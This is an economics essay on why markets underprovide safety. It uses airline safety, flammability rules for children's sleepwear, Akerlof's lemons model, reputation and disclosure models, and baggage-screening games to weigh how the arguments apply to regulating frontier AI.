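# Why markets underprovide safety and what regulation does about it: airlines, flammable clothing and frontier AI

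## Two market failures and two familiar examples

Product safety law stops firms from selling goods and services more dangerous than a stated level. Economists usually defend it by pointing to two main market failures, which are reasons an unregulated market provides less safety than people would think worth paying for. The first is that buyers often cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, so they cannot reward the firm that took more care. The second is that some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. Both apply to air travel and children's nightwear, and both have come up again in the debate over whether governments should set binding standards for artificial intelligence.

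A passenger choosing between two flights can easily compare fares and departure times, but she has no practical way to find out how carefully each airline maintains its aircraft or how well it trains its pilots. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) points out that the only definitive information passengers get about an airline's safety is news of its crashes. Crashes are so rare, and seem to fall so randomly among airlines, that passengers learn little from them. Advertising does not help, because airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their marketing (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*). By the 1930s, according to research by the historian Richard Popp that Gioino cites, carriers avoided even pictures of mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work, since any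 of these might remind readers of crashes.

A parent buying pyjamas for a small child is no better placed. She can feel the cloth and read the price, but she cannot tell how it will react if a sleeve touches a flame. The US government's test, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Test procedure*, requires a laboratory. A technician cuts strips from the fabric, dries them in an oven at 105 °C, hangs each one in a steel cabinet, applies a flame of nearly pure methane and measures how far the char runs. If the char on a set of five strips averages more than 17.8 centimetres, the manufacturer must reject the batch and may not use the cloth for children's sleepwear until it has been reworked and has passed a new test. A parent could not run this test in a shop, and running it at home would destroy the pyjamas.

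So the passenger and the parent both rely, mostly without noticing, on a rule and on the strangers who enforce it.

### What buyers can and cannot see

Economists use the term hidden quality for a property like this, which the seller knows better than the buyer can at the time of sale. The condition of a used car's gearbox is an everyday example. The owner has driven the car for years and knows how the gears shift on a cold morning, while the buyer has only a ten-minute test drive to judge them.

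How much trouble hidden quality causes depends on whether the buyer finds out later, and economists sort goods into three classes on that basis. The buyer can judge the quality of a search good before paying, but learns the quality of an experience good by using it. *Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (Riley, 2026) gives a banana as an example of a search good and a haircut as an example of an experience good. The buyer cannot reliably judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* credits the economist Phillip Nelson with introducing the first two classes in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni with adding credence goods in 1973. It also separates two kinds of ignorance about credence goods. A customer may know what she received but not whether she needed it, as when a mechanic replaces a part that might have lasted another five years. Or she may not even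 know what she received, as when a mechanic charges for a new part but leaves the old one in.

Safety is mostly like the old part left in the car, because buyers usually can't detect the problem even after they have paid. A passenger who lands on time has learned almost nothing about the airline's maintenance, since even careless airlines land safely nearly every time. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful airline crashes once in ten million flights and a careless one once in a million. Someone who takes a thousand flights has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding a crash with the careless airline and a 99.99 per cent chance with the careful one. She could not tell the two apart from a lifetime of flying, even though one is ten times as dangerous.

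The classes shade into one another, and a single product can fall into all of them at once. A reference entry, *SEC classification of goods and services*, lists clothing among the search goods, which is right for colour and cut and wrong for the way the cloth burns. It is more accurate to classify the properties of a product than the product itself:

| | Visible before purchase | Learned in use | Never reliably learned |
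|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Fare, departure time | Legroom, punctuality | Risk of a crash |
| Pyjamas | Price, colour, cut | Comfort, wear in the wash | How fast the cloth burns |

A family whose child's pyjamas catch fire does learn how the fabric burns, which is an exception to the right-hand column. But the family learns this only after buying the pyjamas, and few other buyers hear of it.

Moses and Savage warn against concluding too quickly that firms will always skimp on whatever buyers cannot see. They were unsure whether travellers underestimate or overestimate the chance of an airline accident, and frightened travellers might pay for more safety than the true risk warrants. In some formal models, firms also choose a higher level of safety to build a reputation. But hidden quality certainly weakens the link between the care a firm takes and the money it earns, which gives some firms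 an opportunity to cheat, at least for a while.

### When the victim is not the buyer

The other failure is the safety externality, which is harm from a product or activity that falls on people who are neither its seller nor its buyer, or on other firms. It does not depend on what the buyer knows. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake defect. Brake failure could have injured the people in the car, who had at least some say in buying it or riding in it, but it could just as easily have injured a pedestrian, who had no say.

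Buyers may know all about an externality and still do nothing to reduce it. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes a bakery whose machinery disturbs the neighbours. Customers know about the noise and might well prefer that every bakery in town were quiet. But the noisy bakery can charge less because it doesn't pay for soundproofing, and one customer's purchase makes no noticeable difference to the noise, so people buy the cheaper bread.

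An invented example shows how the two failures differ. Suppose extra maintenance would cost an airline $10 a ticket, and define "expected harm" as the chance of an injury multiplied by its cost in money. In the first case, the maintenance lowers the passenger's own expected harm by $12 and benefits nobody else. A passenger who could see this would pay the extra $10. If she cannot see it, she buys the cheaper ticket, and the airline that spent the money loses her business. Hidden quality causes this failure, and trustworthy information would fix it.

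In the other version, the same $10 of maintenance lowers expected harm by $7 for the passenger and by $6 for people on the ground. The work is worth $13 and costs $10, so the airline ought to do it. But a self-interested passenger will pay at most $7 for it, however well informed she is, so printing an accurate safety score on every ticket wouldn't help the people on the ground. To help them, someone has to make the airline count their $6, either by charging it for the harm or by ordering it to do the maintenance.

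The case for regulation therefore depends on which failure is involved. If the problem is hidden quality, labels, published test results and independent certificates are serious alternatives to a binding rule, and they leave the choice with the buyer. They don't solve an externality, because the risk falls on someone other than the buyer.

Flights are mainly a case of hidden quality, because in most crashes the people aboard, who are the airline's customers, suffer most of the harm. But Moses and Savage treat harm to bystanders, such as people who live under flight paths, as a separate feature of aviation safety. A crash can also hurt other airlines by frightening travellers away from the whole industry.

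Nightwear is harder to classify. Burning pyjamas mainly injure the child wearing them, who neither chose nor paid for them and so is, strictly speaking, a third party to the sale. How much this matters depends on the buyer. A parent who minds her child's burns as much as her own will pay for safer cloth if she can recognise it, so the only remaining problem is that she cannot. A buyer who gives the risk less weight, perhaps because money is short or the pyjamas are a present for someone else's child, does not account for all of the harm to the child. A fire can also spread to others in the house. Still, most of the case for a flammability rule would hold even if every buyer were a devoted parent, because those parents still could not recognise safer cloth.

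### Standards, lawsuits and rival firms

Governments have two main legal tools against these failures. A minimum standard forbids selling or operating below a stated level of safety, such as the ban on driving with tyres worn below a set tread depth. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, as when a shop compensates a customer who slipped on its wet floor. A standard applies to every seller before anyone gets hurt. Under liability, each firm decides how much care to take and must pay for the harm if that care was not enough, so liability prevents accidents only to the extent that firms expect to pay and are able to.

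Liability and safety standards can each address both failures, but a label can't. A court can award damages to a passenger or to the owner of the house the aircraft fell on, and a maintenance rule protects both of them. But a standard also removes the cheaper, slightly riskier product from the market, and some buyers would have chosen that product knowing the risk. Moses and Savage make this point about air fares. They also note that people often travel by car when safer public transport is available, which suggests that they trade some safety for other things.

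Moses and Savage describe how the tools fit together with the formula S = f(E, B, C), where S is the resulting level of safety. E is the economic incentives on firms, including what customers will pay for safety, what it costs to provide, and the pressure from insurance and legal claims. B is what they call surveillance, which covers standards, inspections and penalties. C is the infrastructure that airlines share, such as runways and controlled airspace. Liability therefore works through E and minimum standards through B. The formula does not give the size of each effect, but it shows that the right amount of inspection depends on the incentives firms already have. Moses and Savage thought that in aviation those incentives were not enough on their own. Insurers, for instance, usually set premiums by the record of the whole industry, so an airline that improved its own safety would get little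 of the saving. Moses and Savage also cite earlier work in law and economics that favours using regulation and liability together.

Sellers can also face a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain if all acted, but each has reason not to act alone. At a concert where everyone is standing, the whole audience would see just as well sitting down and would be more comfortable, but the first person to sit sees only backs. Similarly, firms may each be willing to spend more on safety if their rivals did, but fear falling behind if their rivals did not. Such problems are not always bad for the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which every firm would earn more if all of them held their prices, but customers gain because none does. When firms compete by cutting safety, however, the savings come at the expense of customers or bystanders who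 may not know it.

### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and people who want to regulate it already borrow from aviation. Mukunda (2025) answers the question in his title, *How to Regulate AI?*, with "Like Airlines". OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) observed that the airline sector as a whole benefits commercially from governments' vigilance about safety. But it warned that conventional regulation may work less well for AI, because the technology moves quickly and developers know far more about it than regulators do. Askell and colleagues, who were also at OpenAI then, find both market failures in AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and the harm often falls on third parties. For example, a biased tool for assessing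 defendants before trial injures the accused rather than the court that bought it. Kolt (2024) likewise describes developers' underinvestment in safety as a market failure, and contrasts it with civil engineering, where nobody has to ask for a "safe" bridge because safety is part of building one. These papers do not establish how much each failure contributes in AI, and the balance may differ a good deal from that in airlines and clothing. If most of the danger falls on customers, better information might solve much of the problem. If it falls mainly on others, the case for mandatory standards has to rest on the externality and on whether anyone can devise a test for AI models that is as dependable as the flammability test for fabric.

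## Why sellers cut safety that buyers cannot see

When a danger falls mainly on customers, the case for regulation depends on how much hidden quality damages a market, and on whether buyers and sellers can repair that damage without a law. Economists usually start from George Akerlof's article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). When it awarded the economics prize to Akerlof and others, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

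### Akerlof's used cars

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Buyers cannot tell lemons from good cars, so both sell at the same price, which is more than a lemon is worth but less than a good car is. Owners of good cars therefore tend to keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

Akerlof built a small model in which this process destroys the whole market. Owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000 (converting his units to thousands of dollars), and every value in that range is equally common. Buyers would value any given car 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But the buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer.

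At a price of $2,000, every owner is willing to sell. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $2,000. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of cars worth more than that to them withdraw. The average value to owners falls to $750, and a buyer will pay only $1,125. At that price, more owners withdraw and the average falls again. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers, who refuse because 3p/4 is less than p. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, and the lost gain averages $500 a car.

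Good cars go unsold because their owners know more about them than buyers do. If both sides could see the cars' quality, all the cars would sell. They would also sell if neither side could, because an owner who knew no more than the buyer would have no reason to hold back the better cars. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance. Customers know more about their own health than the insurer does, and each rise in the premium drives away the healthier ones.

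### A worked example

Unlike the car owners in Akerlof's paper, a manufacturer chooses the quality of what it sells, so it has a more direct temptation to cut safety. Suppose a product comes in two versions. The unsafe version costs $20 to make and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury that costs the buyer $10,000, so its expected harm is $10. The safe version costs $24 to make and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same injury, so its expected harm is $1. The extra $4 prevents $9 of expected harm, a net gain of $5.

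If buyers could tell the two versions apart, competition would push the price of each down towards its cost. Buyers would then choose the safe version, because its price plus expected harm would be about $25 ($24 plus $1), compared with $30 ($20 plus $10) for the other.

Now suppose the two versions look alike, so they have to sell for the same price. At $30, a seller makes $6 on a safe unit and $10 on an unsafe one. The unsafe version earns $4 more at every price, so every seller chooses it. Competition then brings the price down to $20, where anyone still making the safe version would lose $4 on each unit. Buyers pay $20 and bear $10 of expected harm, a total of $30, when the safe version would have cost them $25 in total. Sellers only cover their costs in either case, so they don't gain the $5 that buyers lose.

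Sellers would still have little incentive to make the safe version if buyers knew only the industry's average injury rate. Imagine 100 sellers of equal size, one of which switches to the safe version. The average expected harm falls by 9 cents, so buyers will pay 9 cents more for a unit from any of the 100. The seller that switched has spent $4 a unit to earn 9 cents, while its 99 rivals have each gained 9 cents a unit without spending anything. Akerlof made the general point that when buyers judge quality by an average, the return on good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, and very little goes to the seller who provided it.

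Some sales are also lost. A customer who values the product at $28, leaving aside any injury, would gain $3 from buying the safe version at a true cost of $25. She would lose $2 by buying the unsafe one at a true cost of $30, so she buys nothing. Akerlof counted such lost sales as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated customers lose.

A law that banned the unsafe version, or made sellers pay for injuries, would change these sums. But markets also have their own remedies, and Akerlof listed several, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. He observed that chain restaurants tend to be along highways between cities, where few customers know the local places. A brand name lets those customers punish the chain for a bad meal by avoiding all its restaurants in future.

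### When reputation keeps a firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that kind of punishment is enough. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise of quality and that managers placed no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed conditions very favourable to reputation, in which every customer would know by the next period if a firm had cheated one of them, and nobody would forget. Even then, they found, a firm selling at the ordinary competitive price would always cheat, because at that price an honest firm only covers its costs and has no future profit to lose.

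A firm therefore stays honest only if its price exceeds its cost. Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour. To calculate the premium needed, let m be the firm's margin (the price minus the cost of a safe unit) and let s be the saving from secretly supplying an unsafe unit. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next period, and let d be the chance per period that buyers discover the cheating, after which they never return.

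A firm that cheats for one period gains s. An honest firm can look forward to m in every later period, and that stream is worth δm + δ²m + δ³m and so on, which adds up to δm/(1 − δ). Cheating puts the stream at risk with probability d. The firm stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

dδm/(1 − δ) ≥ s, or m ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δd).

The condition is the same for a firm that plans to cheat for longer, because a firm that cheats unnoticed in one period faces the same choice in the next. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, reached an equivalent formula and gave safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), also concludes that high-quality goods must sell above cost to keep firms from cutting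 quality for a quick profit.

In the worked example s is $4. If δ is 0.9, the required margin depends on d as follows:

| Chance per period that buyers find out | Margin needed per unit | Would informed buyers pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.44 | Yes |
| 50% | $0.89 | Yes |
| 10% | $4.44 | Yes, just |
| 5% | $8.89 | No |
| 1% | $44.44 | No |

The last column follows from the $5 that safety is worth in this example. The unsafe version costs a buyer $30 in all, including expected harm. The safe version still carries $1 of expected harm, so she will pay up to $29 for it if she trusts the firm to supply it. It costs $24 to make, so the margin cannot exceed $5. Once the chance of discovery drops below about 9 per cent, a firm needs a larger margin than that to stay honest, and reputation fails. Klein and Leffler allowed for this outcome, in which a price that would keep firms honest exists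 but is more than the extra quality is worth to buyers.

The chance of discovery, d, is lower when accidents are rare. If buyers discover that a product is unsafe only when it injures someone, and each unsafe unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, a firm that sells 700 unsafe units in a period has about an even chance of being discovered, while a firm that sells ten has about a 1 per cent chance. Buyers can therefore discipline large, well-known firms more easily than small ones, provided that news of an injury reaches other buyers and they know whose product caused it. Klein and Leffler noted that when news travels poorly, the profit margin needed to keep a firm from cutting safety is higher.

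An injury is also weak evidence of cheating, because a firm that sells 700 safe units still has a 7 per cent chance of injuring someone in the period. If buyers leave any firm after one injury, honest firms sometimes lose their customers too. That makes honesty less valuable, so the margin needed to keep firms of this size honest rises from about $0.89 to about $1.64. Buyers could instead forgive a first injury, but then a careless firm would keep its customers for longer.

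The margin needed also depends on the discount factor δ, which is lower for goods that people buy only every few years and for firms that may not survive to earn future profits. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the margin needed at a 50 per cent chance of discovery rises from $0.89 to $8, which is more than buyers would pay. If everyone knows when a firm will close, it has no reason to supply good quality in its final period, so customers will not pay extra then. Klein and Leffler showed that this removes the reason to supply good quality in the period before, and so on back to the first period. Good quality can survive if buyers know that the firm will close some day but not when.

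In both Klein and Leffler's model and Shapiro's, the margin is high enough that no firm cheats. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, thought this unrealistic because customers encounter cheating fairly often. They added random shocks to firms' costs, so that some firms with good reputations have unusually high costs and deliver low quality at the high-quality price. Customers know roughly how many firms are doing this but not which ones, so when they pay a reputable firm's higher price, they get only a good chance of high quality.

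New firms also have difficulty building a reputation for safety. In Shapiro's account, a new firm must sell good products at the price of low-quality ones until customers recognise them, and its later margin makes up for this early loss. That is plausible for a restaurant, whose customers can judge the food as soon as they taste it. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that better firms end up with more customers even when customers judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But with safety, nearly all of a careless firm's customers are satisfied too, so a careful newcomer may have to sell at a loss for years before its accident record looks any different from a careless rival's.

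### When safe firms reveal themselves

A safe firm could try to avoid the wait by telling buyers what it knows. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both argued in 1981 that firms might do this without any law requiring it, because buyers would treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose ten firms make similar products whose expected harms are $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $10 a unit. If no firm discloses its figure, buyers assume the average, $5.50. The safest firm can gain up to $4.50 a unit by proving that its figure is $1, so it publishes. The average for the nine silent firms is now $6, so the $2 firm has a reason to publish too. Each disclosure raises the average for the firms that remain silent, which gives the next safest firm a reason to publish, until only the most dangerous firm is left. It has nothing to gain by publishing, but buyers can now infer that its figure is $10.

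*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never deal with it again. Its example is a seller of closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, she concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the true number.

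This would solve the problem in the worked example, but it depends on strong assumptions. Sellers must be unable to lie, either because the law punishes false claims or because buyers can easily check claims after the sale and get their money back if they are false. Buyers can easily count apples, but to check a claimed injury rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need records covering tens of thousands of units. A laboratory test, such as the one for flammable sleepwear, can let outsiders check claims about a hidden property, but only if someone knows how to test for it.

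To infer danger from a seller's silence, buyers must also know that the seller has the information. If a firm might not have tested its product, its silence could mean that it doesn't know whether the product is safe, and some firms would then do better not to test. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can be misinformed about the safety of what they are developing, and that even specialists find it very hard to explain the decisions of neural networks, the type of system behind modern AI. A developer's silence about a danger is therefore harder to interpret than a missing label on a box of apples.

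The argument also relies on buyers noticing what a seller has left out and assuming the worst. Few parents who see no burn rating on a pair of pyjamas will conclude that it is the most flammable pair in the shop. Airlines have long kept safety out of their advertising, which does not fit the theory well either. If passengers reasoned like Grossman's buyers, they would have assumed that any airline silent about safety was as dangerous as possible, and careful airlines would have had to advertise their safety.

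Grossman proposed that when nobody can verify quality directly, sellers could offer a warranty against something observable, such as a breakdown. In the worked example, a seller could promise to pay $10,000 to any injured customer. The promise would cost the maker of the safe version $1 a unit on average and the maker of the unsafe version $10. Their full costs would then be $25 and $30, so the safe firm could charge less for a product with the same guarantee, and buyers would not need to know how either firm made it.

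A firm may be unable to pay what such a promise requires if the injuries come years later or many come at once. Grossman also assumed that the chance of a breakdown depended only on the seller's quality. But a child's burns depend partly on whether someone left matches within reach, and a firm that insured every burn would be paying for that carelessness too. Shapiro cited such problems as a reason perfect guarantees are not feasible. He added that many guarantees run out early, such as a one-year guarantee on a washing machine expected to last ten.

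### When buyers misjudge the risk

The calculations so far assume that buyers cannot recognise the unsafe version but know how dangerous it is. Real buyers may misjudge the danger too. In a 1977 model by the economist Michael Spence, consumers misjudge how likely a product is to fail, and the market generally provides the wrong level of reliability as a result. Some later work assumes that consumers err in only one direction. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, for instance, analyses a market in which consumers underestimate their losses from defective products. As Moses and Savage warned, air travellers could either underestimate or overestimate the danger.

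Reputation works much better when buyers overestimate the danger than when they underestimate it. Suppose buyers think both versions are three times as dangerous as they are. They then believe the safe version prevents $27 of harm instead of $9, so they will pay a firm they trust a margin of up to $23. Reputation can then keep firms honest even when the chance of discovery is as low as 2 per cent. If buyers instead think both versions are half as dangerous as they are, they put the benefit at $4.50 and will pay a margin of only 50 cents. The chance of discovery would then have to be almost 90 per cent for reputation to keep firms honest.

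Exaggerated fear can even lead to too much safety. A third version might cost $2 more than the safe one and remove the last $1 of expected harm. It would be a waste of money, but buyers who believe it prevents $3 of harm will pay for it if they can recognise it. Moses and Savage's caution against assuming that markets provide too little safety is therefore justified when buyers can tell careful firms from careless ones, for example by a brand they trust.

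When buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones, fear does not make products safer. Frightened buyers offer less for every unit, and the unsafe version is still $4 cheaper to make. A customer who values the product at $40 but believes it carries $30 of expected harm will pay at most $10, which is less than either version costs to produce. She goes without a product that would have been worth buying even in its unsafe form. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) gives another reason to expect too little quality, even when buyers are not mistaken, which is that reputation rewards good quality only after a delay. If sellers set their quality once and for all, and buyers' expectations turn out to be correct, that quality is always lower than it would be if buyers could see it from the start.

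## Why firms may not raise safety alone

Although a firm can build a brand or offer a warranty by itself, some kinds of safety are profitable only if several firms provide them together. In those cases, a firm may not improve safety alone, even though it would like the whole industry to do so.

### Helmets and the logic of groups

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why professional hockey players did not wear helmets, published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick. One player said that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the other players did. If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he promised to start wearing a helmet whatever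 anybody said, but Schelling noted that he had not.

Later accounts add secret votes, in which players almost always favoured a helmet rule, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). The journalist James Surowiecki, quoted in *N.H.L and fuel-economy*, explained that a bareheaded player had slightly better peripheral vision and looked fearless. A player can consistently vote for the rule and still skate without a helmet, because the vote is about what everyone wears, while his own helmet would protect only him and put him at a small disadvantage against the other players.

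The economist Mancur Olson had already made a general argument of this kind in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that the members of a large group will not act on a shared interest, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want, unless somebody forces them to or separately rewards those who contribute. Each member bears the whole burden of his own contribution, gets only a small part of the benefit, and enjoys what the others provide in any case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had contributed. Its example is air pollution, which governments limit by law because few people would cut their own share voluntarily.

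Olson made an exception for small groups. Their members may voluntarily provide some of a shared benefit, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the largest members tend to pay more than their share of the cost. For instance, an airline with half the flights at an airport might pay for a new ground radar by itself because it would get half the benefit, while the small airlines there would get the rest without paying.

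Schelling showed that some of these problems can be solved without coercion. When a country switches the side of the road it drives on, no driver wants to switch first, but each wants to switch once they expect everyone else to. Other improvements collapse without enforcement, because each person would gain by dropping out even if everyone else complied. Firms can face either kind of problem over the same safety measure, depending on how much it costs.

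### Bags from a careless airline

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines how airlines decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in itself, but not in bags transferred from other carriers, because there is no time to search those before departure. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta and reached the plane at Heathrow by way of Frankfurt, and nobody inspected the bag at either airport.

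The simplest version of the model has two identical airlines. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of losing a plane to a bag it checked in, and the loss costs it L. If its rival does not screen, the airline also has a probability q of losing a plane to one of the rival's bags. Screening costs c and removes the risk from the airline's own bags but not from the rival's. Two bombs on the same plane do no more damage than one.

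If the rival screens, screening saves an airline an expected loss of pL, so it screens when c is below pL. If the rival does not screen, the airline's expected loss is pL + (1 − p)qL without screening, and its total expected cost is c + qL with it. Screening is then worth only p(1 − q)L, because the rival's bag might destroy the plane anyway.

In an early draft, Kunreuther and Heal set p at 0.1, q at 0.2 and L at 1,000, which makes the arithmetic easy but the danger absurdly high. Screening is then worth 100 to an airline whose rival screens and 80 to one whose rival does not. They set the cost at 95. Costs of 90 and 110 lead to two quite different problems, as the expected cost to one airline shows:

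| | Rival screens | Rival does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, at a cost of 90 | 90 | 290 |
| Screen, at a cost of 110 | 110 | 310 |
| Do not screen | 100 | 280 |

If screening costs 90, each airline does best by doing whatever the other does. If both screen, neither can save money by stopping. If neither does, an airline that started alone would pay 290 instead of 280. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although one costs each airline 90 and the other 280. The phrase "race to the bottom" fits this case best, since each firm cuts safety because its rival does or may. A credible promise to screen could be enough to prevent it. An airline should screen if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival will. At Kunreuther and Heal's cost of 95, that chance would have to be above 75 per cent.

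If screening costs 110, an airline does better by not screening, whatever its rival does. Neither airline therefore screens, and each bears an expected loss of 280 when both could have been safe for 110 each. Promises do not solve this, because an airline that believed its rival's promise would save 10 by breaking its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires some kind of enforcement.

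A government could fine airlines that do not screen. If screening costs 110, a fine of more than 30 would make screening the better choice for an airline even if its rival did not screen. If screening costs 90, a fine of more than 10 would be enough, and the government could abolish the fine once both airlines were screening. If screening costs 110, the government would have to keep the fine, because without it each airline would save 10 by no longer screening.

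Rival airlines can also enforce screening on each other. Kunreuther and Heal's model covers a single period, but real airlines deal with each other repeatedly. If each could see whether the other was screening, it could threaten to stop as soon as the other did. Skipping screening to save 10 once would then cost an airline 170 in every later period. But the threat works only if airlines can check on each other, and a skipped search is much harder to notice than a cut in fares.

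Liability could also lead airlines to screen bags. Kunreuther and Heal calculated that if an airline had to pay for the damage its bags did on other carriers' planes, it would screen whenever c was below (p + q)L, which is 300 here. But it is hard to prove which airline's bag caused the damage. After Lockerbie, forensic experts needed many months to find out which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from. Ordinary insurance does not help much, because an insurer covers its own customer's losses regardless of who caused them. A careless airline's premium therefore does not include the danger to others. A single insurer covering both airlines would have a reason to make both screen.

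### When there are more than two firms

In Kunreuther and Heal's version with many airlines, each careless airline's dangerous bags are equally likely to end up with any of the others. Suppose there are ten airlines and the other figures stay the same. If screening costs 90, an airline will screen as long as no more than four of its nine rivals are careless. If five airlines commit to screening, each of the other five has at most four careless rivals, so it will want to screen too. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) call the smallest group whose commitment leads every other airline to screen the minimum critical coalition. They show that persuading this group is the cheapest way to get the whole industry to screen.

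If screening costs 110, no group of airlines is large enough to persuade the rest to join, because an airline saves 10 by staying out even if all nine others screen. But a group may still gain by screening together. Schelling used the letter k for the smallest number of people who gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. Here k is three. If three airlines screen, each has an expected cost of about 256, compared with 265 if nobody screens. The other seven do even better, at about 214 each. Any of the three could cut its cost to about 231 by leaving, so they would need a binding contract to stay together.

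The number of firms matters far more when one failure can harm all of them. A bomb destroys a single plane, but a virus on one unprotected computer can spread to every machine on the network. Suppose an owner has a 0.1 chance of losing 1,000 through her own computer, and the same chance of losing it through each unprotected neighbour. She would pay up to 90 for protection if she had one such neighbour, 39 with nine, and less than 1 with fifty. Owners in a large network of unprotected computers therefore have almost no reason to protect their own.

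In some other cases, one party's carelessness gives others a reason to take more care. Kunreuther and Heal contrast baggage screening with vaccination against influenza. The fewer people are vaccinated, the more likely an unvaccinated person is to catch the disease, so some people will pay for the vaccine even if nobody else does. Burglar alarms work in a similar way. A visible alarm sends the burglar to the house next door, which gives the neighbour a reason to buy one too. The claim that firms cannot raise safety alone therefore depends on showing that careless rivals make a firm's own precautions less valuable, or at least harder to pay for.

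### A reputation held in common

One airline's accident can also harm other airlines by frightening their passengers. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* models a group's reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by how the group has behaved. A newcomer may therefore suffer for what earlier members did, even if those members have left. In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett called this kind of problem a "reputation commons", comparing a shared reputation to a pasture that every farmer can use but none has enough reason to protect.

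Suppose there are five airlines of the same size, and an accident at one costs it $40 million in lost bookings and the other four $15 million each, or $100 million in total. If preventing the accident would cost $50 million, the airline won't do it just to protect its own bookings, even though prevention would save the industry $100 million. Its rivals stand to lose $60 million between them, so they have a reason to share the expense, inspect its maintenance or refuse its connecting passengers until it improves. Aviation's joint safety programmes are at least consistent with this incentive. But inspections also cost money, and each rival would prefer the other three to pay for them, so Olson's problem applies to the policing too.

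An airline's incentive to prevent accidents depends on where frightened passengers go. If they move to another airline, rivals gain from the accident and have no commercial reason to prevent the next one. The airline at fault then bears the whole loss, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. We can settle which effect is larger only by studying what happens to rivals after real accidents.

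Shared reputation also gives firms a reason not to compare their safety in public. Suppose each of the five airlines has 100 customers, and one advertises that it is safer than the rest. The campaign reminds people of crashes, so 5 per cent of all travellers stop flying, but it wins over 3 per cent of the rivals' remaining customers. The advertiser then has about 106 customers and each rival has 92. If all five ran such campaigns, with the same effect each time, their gains from one another would cancel out and each would have about 77 customers.

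The airlines would therefore all gain by keeping quiet about safety, though each would be tempted to mention it. They have long avoided the subject in advertising, which fits this account. The account also suggests why Grossman's argument, in which safe firms reveal themselves one after another, might fail in a market like this. A shared reputation leads firms to police each other privately, but it can also lead them to protect the industry's sales by withholding the information passengers would need to choose a careful airline.

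### When firms ask for rules

A firm may ask for a rule that it would not follow voluntarily, as the hockey players did. In the two-airline example, both airlines would vote for compulsory screening at any cost between 100 and 280, but neither would screen voluntarily if they expected to deal with each other only once. At costs between 80 and 100, they might also ask for a rule so that neither is left screening alone.

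Price competition can have the same effect where accidents do not spread from one firm to another. A nightwear maker whose owners care about burns cannot easily sell safe pyjamas beside cheaper ones that look the same. If the law banned the cheaper kind, the firm could use safer cloth without losing customers to a rival. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation of this sort, which would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition technology. They explain that companies may prefer to build systems nobody can misuse, but the safeguards may cost more than they bring in if no law forbids the misuse and the company is not liable for it.

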